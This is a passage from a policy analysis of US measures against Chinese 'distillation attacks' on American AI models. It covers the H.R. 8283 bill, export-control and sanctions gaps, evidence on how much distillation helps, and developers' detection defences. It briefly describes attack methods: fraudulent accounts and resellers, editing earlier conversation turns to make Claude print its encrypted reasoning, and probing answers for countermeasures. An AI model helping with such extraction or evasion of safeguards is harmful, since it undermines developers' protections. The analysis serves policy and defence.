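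The list itself carries no penalty. Any penalty would come from being added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom US companies may not export controlled items without a licence. An interagency committee would have to vote within 210 days on whether to add attackers, their helpers and affiliates in which they own at least 50%.

This provision is poorly drafted. It covers only entities that routine monitoring identifies "after the date of the completion of the assessment". In the example, the committee would have to vote by 30 July on companies identified since 30 June, but not on any company named in the main assessment. If Commerce found in June that DeepSeek had conducted attacks, the bill would not require a vote on it. Just Security reads the provision more broadly, as covering everyone identified in the assessment process, and the sponsors probably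 intended this. Commerce could still add DeepSeek under its existing powers.

The bill's harshest measure is blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and stop Americans from dealing with it. The bill allows the president to impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) but doesn't require it. Just Security argues that this discretion is useful, because the president could hold back sanctions in return for verifiable promises to stop. But IEEPA already allows such sanctions once the president has declared an emergency, and the bill, unlike some sanctions laws, doesn't waive that requirement. The bill therefore seems to add little to the president's powers. Its main additions are the compulsory assessment and the public list.

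The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the programme would need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. That seems a small staff for investigating companies that allegedly use tens of thousands of false accounts, even with help from the intelligence agencies. The office also expected the bill to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties.

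### The gap in the Entity List

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might not stop an American company from answering its prompts. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. When Moonshot queries Claude, the model stays on a server in the United States and only the answer leaves the country. Since 2009 Commerce has generally treated remote use of a computer or program as a service rather than an export. Exceptions include knowingly supporting certain weapons or military-intelligence work, but an ordinary coding question wouldn't normally fall under them.

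The Commerce Department put Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernisation. It was nonetheless one of the six companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September 2026.

Commerce evidently found some way to apply export controls to a hosted model in its June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable. But that order affects one developer and does not set a rule that every provider must follow. H.R. 8283 would not create such a rule either.

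Two other measures could restrict access to US AI models. The president could use IEEPA to prohibit Americans from providing AI services to named companies, without freezing those companies' property. The Treasury similarly banned the supply of certain IT and cloud services to Russia in 2024. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled items. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced US chips through the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

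| Measure | Who must act | Would it stop a US company from answering Moonshot's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Interagency committee led by Commerce | Usually not |
| IEEPA services ban | President | Yes, if it covers access to AI models |
| IEEPA blocking sanctions | President | Yes, along with nearly all other business |
| Remote Access Security Act | Congress, then Commerce | Only if Commerce applies it to AI models |

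The services ban fits distillation better. The president could impose it quickly and limit it to a few companies. But it carries a legal risk, because IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A distiller could argue that Claude's answers are information too. The Treasury usually reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, which would exclude an answer written on request. A court might accept that reading, but none seems to have considered it for a chatbot.

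The Remote Access Security Act would avoid this problem because it amends export-control law instead. But Commerce would first have to decide that a hosted model is a controlled item, or that querying a model counts as remote access to the controlled chips it runs on. In May 2025, Commerce said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models. The Act would suit a lasting system of licences better than a quick response to one company.

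Anthropic already refuses Chinese-owned customers, so either measure would mainly change who is responsible for keeping them out. A cloud host or reseller that serves a banned company now risks only a contract dispute. Under either measure it could face government penalties, so it would have more reason to check who its customers are.

Just Security proposes escalating in stages, starting with Entity List entries for the Chinese developers. If those failed, the government would impose intermediate IEEPA measures, then full blocking sanctions on the developers, with further action against the account resellers. Because of the gap in the Entity List, the first stage would punish Moonshot without cutting off its access to Claude. The government could instead start with the resellers. This would disrupt fewer American businesses, because many use Chinese open-weight models but few have reason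 to deal with a seller of false accounts.

### Objections to the drafting

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, wants Congress to pass H.R. 8283, but only after changing it. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects most strongly to the role of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and can forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction.

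Her change would weaken the bill very little. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February all involved fraudulent accounts, so the narrower definition would still cover them, while the Toronto company would no longer count as an attacker. The main gap would be Chinese-owned companies that openly use a subsidiary's real name in a country Anthropic serves. Congress could cover them with a separate rule on ownership.

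Maldonado also worries that the public list would be based on the developers' own accusations. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each name, even where the sources must stay secret. Just Security answers that Entity List and IEEPA decisions are already based on undisclosed records, and that regular reports would make the process more open. The reports might also show how much each Chinese company depends on distillation, which the public record doesn't show.

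That answer is a stronger argument for the reports to Congress than for the list. The bill forbids the Commerce Department to disclose a developer's confidential information on the list without permission, so a company could be listed without learning what it had allegedly done. A public summary would be compatible with everything Just Security argues the bill should do.

The bill excludes training that follows the model owner's terms or has the owner's express permission, which leaves developers to decide what research is allowed. For example, a university in Zurich would need Anthropic's approval to train a competing model in order to study distillation. Maldonado proposes explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. The case for protecting open-source work is weaker, because the bill covers only extraction from closed models, and she is worried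 that politicians might later extend it.

Maldonado also asks the government to explain how its own practices are consistent with the bill. The Defense Department wants models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. Commercial models often refuse military requests, so officials may be tempted to use training to get around the refusals. Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully licensed model is different from using fraudulent accounts, but wants the law to make that distinction clear.

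Other supporters focus on penalties. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the bill closes a loophole that lets China avoid chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own (FDD Action (2026)). In June, its *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for sanctions that make attacks "cost more than they yield". This argument supports acting against distillation, but it applies equally well to a bill with Maldonado's changes.

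### The position in December 2026

H.R. 8283 appears not to have had a House floor vote, and Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Its best chance of passing quickly was as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. Huizenga's June amendment would have added the whole text to the House version of that bill. But the only floor amendment listed under his name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns technology transfers to Australia and Britain, so the model-theft text apparently never reached the floor.

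The House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move that month to add three export-control measures aimed at China. These seem to have been bills on chips and chipmaking equipment rather than H.R. 8283. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft. Negotiators can add provisions late, so H.R. 8283 could still become law as part of the defence bill.

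In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks, including distillation (Congressional Record (2026)). It would not sanction anyone. A bipartisan bill from October, which would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks, also focuses on defence rather than punishment (Johnson (2026)).

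The executive branch could act without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but none appear to have followed. By mid-October, Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from US models, and made five groups of non-binding recommendations. One group, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up about one page, compared with five pages on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

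## Would the restrictions work, and what would they cost?

All these measures, from sanctions to better defences, can slow Chinese developers only as much as distillation now helps them. Nobody has published a direct measurement of that help. Researchers have estimated it from the number of tokens extracted and from experiments on smaller models, and their evidence suggests that the benefit is real but probably not decisive.

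### How much does distillation contribute?

After Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February, Lambert estimated how much data they had collected. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for roughly 16 million exchanges. He thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, the refinement that follows initial training on a huge body of text. For comparison, his own team had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for its open model Olmo 3.

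CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, compares Lambert's total with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. Even split three ways, CNAS argues, the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would actually be about 8 to 21 times R1's figure, and the shares were far from equal:

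| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Yet Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek is one of China's strongest developers. Distillation may matter less than the accusations suggest, or DeepSeek may have got more of its data from other American models, as the NSA, CISA and FBI allege.

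These token counts are crude. A long coding session can easily fill 10,000 tokens, but a request to grade an answer may produce only a few hundred, so DeepSeek's true figure could be much lower. The counts also don't show what a company did with the answers. It may have used some only to clean other data and discarded many, and Lambert notes that training a model on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes it worse. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, so the true totals may be higher.

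Experiments give a better idea of how much distillation helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines models DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, of R1's output. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary models with similar scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed at least a hundred times less. Small models learned less from R1, which scored 71.5% on GPQA. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% and the 1.5-billion version 33.8%. According to an Epoch footnote, the distilled models had access to R1's full probabilities, which Claude's customers don't get, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text.

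Because the savings varied so much between the two tests, Epoch also looked at models that perform well across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's mini models, which it distils from larger ones, seem to have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

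Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made a Chinese company's compute four times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half. The company would still be behind, but losing access to Claude would set it back. This scenario is probably the most favorable to a ban, because none of Epoch's examples is a frontier-sized Chinese model trained on Claude's answers. Lambert adds that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

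A decisive experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS considers this impractical because analysts have neither the Chinese company's starting model nor its private training data, and the distilled data is spread across several American hosts. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to the next generation of models. CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments instead, and Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study the question before Congress adopts stronger measures. Both proposals seem right. A smaller study couldn't determine how much Kimi K3 gained from Claude, but it could show which uses of a teacher model help most.

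This evidence doesn't fully support the three agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. CNAS offers some indirect support, including a Fudan University researcher's remark that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also argues that competent firms wouldn't run such campaigns if they didn't benefit from them. But the campaigns were cheap enough that a modest benefit would have justified them. Even at Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million to $16 million.

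Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress without stopping it. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own method of running many agents together. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distillation as useful but "far from being the primary driver of progress". These views are compatible with a weaker version of the agencies' claim, in which a company could organise its data work around Claude but need only some months to rebuild that work without Claude.

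A Chinese developer cut off from closed US models could also distil open-weight ones, which requires no account. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Once one Chinese developer has distilled Claude and released the resulting model's weights, others can distil that model. A ban that missed one or two companies could therefore lose much of its effect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

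### Can developers detect and stop it?

A request to fix a program looks the same whether the customer wants working software or training data. Developers therefore look for patterns across many requests. They check customers' identities and payment details, where requests come from, what the prompts ask for, and whether many accounts behave alike. A developer can see all of this when customers use its own API.

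But many customers reach the models in other ways. Amazon's cloud service, which hosts Claude, promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with model developers. Routing services such as OpenRouter send customers' requests to several hosts under their own credentials, and unauthorised resellers mix distillation with ordinary traffic. Each company may see only a harmless-looking part of a campaign. CNAS notes that cloud hosts also have less reason to investigate, since their business doesn't depend on any one developer staying ahead.

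Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Many hide their models' full reasoning traces, and they can alter what they send to suspected distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies check the quality of answers to spot such countermeasures.

Anthropic announced stronger defences on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that these defences cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this is measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is now 10 to 100 times lower.

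Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the main change, which protects Claude's reasoning. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Distillers had found they could get Claude to print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's system now checks for such edits and either rejects the request or, if the customer chooses, removes the reasoning before Claude sees it. On the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts.

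This disclosure also matters for the trade-secret argument, which Sokhansanj rejected partly for lack of evidence that distillers had obtained hidden reasoning. If Anthropic can show in court that they did, its trade-secret claim will be much stronger.

Anthropic's reported reduction is impressive, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller that became better at hiding would look like one that had stopped. Distillers can also still collect ordinary answers, which are useful for fine-tuning. According to Zhou, Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other American providers adopted similar defences. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that company defences could reduce the need for government action.

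The detection system's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but when distillation is rare, many of the requests it flags could still be innocent. If distillers sent one in a thousand of 10 million requests and the system caught 90% of those, it would correctly flag 9,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag 9,990 innocent requests, more than half of all those flagged. If distillers sent one request in twenty, only about 2% of flagged requests would be innocent, so it makes sense to be strictest with the groups of accounts where abuse is common.

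### Sharing information

Companies could identify a distillation campaign spread across their services by comparing what they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to help its members do this, though xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. If OpenAI and Amazon recorded matching codes, they would know that the same campaign might be targeting both of them, without showing each other their customers' text. The method would work best on prompts that distillers reuse with few changes.

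Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, which makes US AI companies cautious about working together against distillers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might worry that a joint decision to exclude a customer would look like collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an antitrust exemption for such sharing. But distillers misuse a commercial service rather than install malware or break into a network, so it isn't clear that the exemption covers sharing information about them.

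The Stored Communications Act raises a separate problem because it restricts providers from disclosing customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but nobody has settled whether that covers routine sharing across a whole industry. CNAS wants the two agencies to confirm that companies may share technical signals without the content of prompts. Official guidance would reassure company lawyers, but it wouldn't bind a court, and CNAS accepts that guidance could only clarify the existing exceptions.

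The 2015 law is close to expiring. Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Utilities, banks and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035 through the defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Renewal would remove the doubt about distillation only if Congress mentioned distillation explicitly, as the antitrust exemption that Schiff and Banks proposed in July would.

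Johnson reports that the bipartisan bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would instead direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange between open models. The standards would mostly help smaller developers that can't build a detection system like Anthropic's.

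One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that China will stay six to twelve months behind the United States at 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake it when American investment falters. Distillation alone wouldn't allow China to overtake the United States, because it mainly helps a company catch up. The other sponsor, George Whitesides, argues more modestly that each month's delay gives developers time to build safeguards. His argument holds even if Fedasiuk is right that a ban would only slow China down.

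### What would the restrictions cost?

The defences already burden some customers. Software that shortens long conversations or changes Claude's tools partway through may need rewriting to pass Anthropic's new check. Customers who drop the reasoning instead may use significantly more tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still charge for it. According to Zhou, Anthropic acknowledges lost revenue and disruption. These burdens seem tolerable for most businesses, particularly if Anthropic refunds customers it wrongly flags.

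Researchers could lose more. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity. Hiding a model's reasoning affects researchers too. Lambert recalls that prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's visible traces, which Google later hid, probably for fear of distillation. He also says that American academics and open-model builders worried about AI developers' terms of service until 2024, when they saw that the developers weren't enforcing them against small projects. A law that penalised breaches of those terms could make them worry again, even if it didn't cover them.

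American developers of open-weight models are in an especially awkward position. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that they may lawfully learn from Chinese open models, as Thinking Machines did when it used Kimi K2.5 for Inkling, but not from GPT or Claude. Sequoia has an interest in cheap models, but the contracts for GPT and Claude support its claim. Congress may also restrict learning from Chinese models. According to Zhou, the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models substantially derived from those of listed Chinese companies, including through distillation. The list includes Moonshot, which makes Kimi. If the small amount of early training data from Kimi counted as substantial, Thinking Machines could not sell Inkling to the Pentagon.

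Restricting distillation would leave more power with the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model without outside help. Fedasiuk warns that stopping distillation outright would protect two or three laboratories and harm everyone else, so he favours sanctions for fraud and not for the technique. Sokhansanj is also concerned about this concentration of power. A narrow rule against false accounts would harm competition much less than one that enforced every no-competition clause.

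China could also carry out the countermeasures it threatened in September, which Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In April 2025 China answered US tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and the resulting shortages interrupted some car production. A similar response could easily cost American industry more than the distillation did. The risk is probably lower if Washington bans AI services to a few companies than if it freezes those companies' property.

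### The case for acting anyway

Anthropic argued in its February report that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a model trained on Claude's coding answers learns to code from data that contains few refusals. In October, Anthropic gave the example of Zhipu, which it accuses of distilling US models' cyber capabilities. But a Chinese company that trained its model without Claude could leave out the safeguards too, and users can often strip them from open-weight models. The danger from distillation is therefore the extra capability it provides. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to test for this by checking whether existing open models already offer the same help.

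The military argument has a similar gap. CNAS cites a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that worked with a company on a system running on DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese models, but it doesn't show that distillation made the system more effective. DeepSeek also had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report. CNAS's warning about future cyberattacks is more worrying, because distillers can aim their prompts at particular skills and Epoch found the largest savings on a narrow test.

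The argument that distillation weakens chip controls has the best support. The distiller gains little from the computing used to generate Claude's answers. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters at a time (Anthropic doesn't publish the number), generating 400 billion tokens took about 8 × 10²² operations, or 2% of what Epoch AI estimates for training R1. The distiller saves more computing by not having to build a model capable of giving those answers. If Epoch's several-fold estimate is right, that saving offsets a good part of the disadvantage chip controls are meant to create.

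Distillation also makes chip controls more important, because a Chinese company still needs chips to train on Claude's answers, run reinforcement learning and serve its customers. CNAS wants to strengthen restrictions on both chips and distillation. Lambert thinks limits on chip sales would achieve far more, since smuggling tens of thousands of chips is much harder than getting access to a model that American companies sell to the public.
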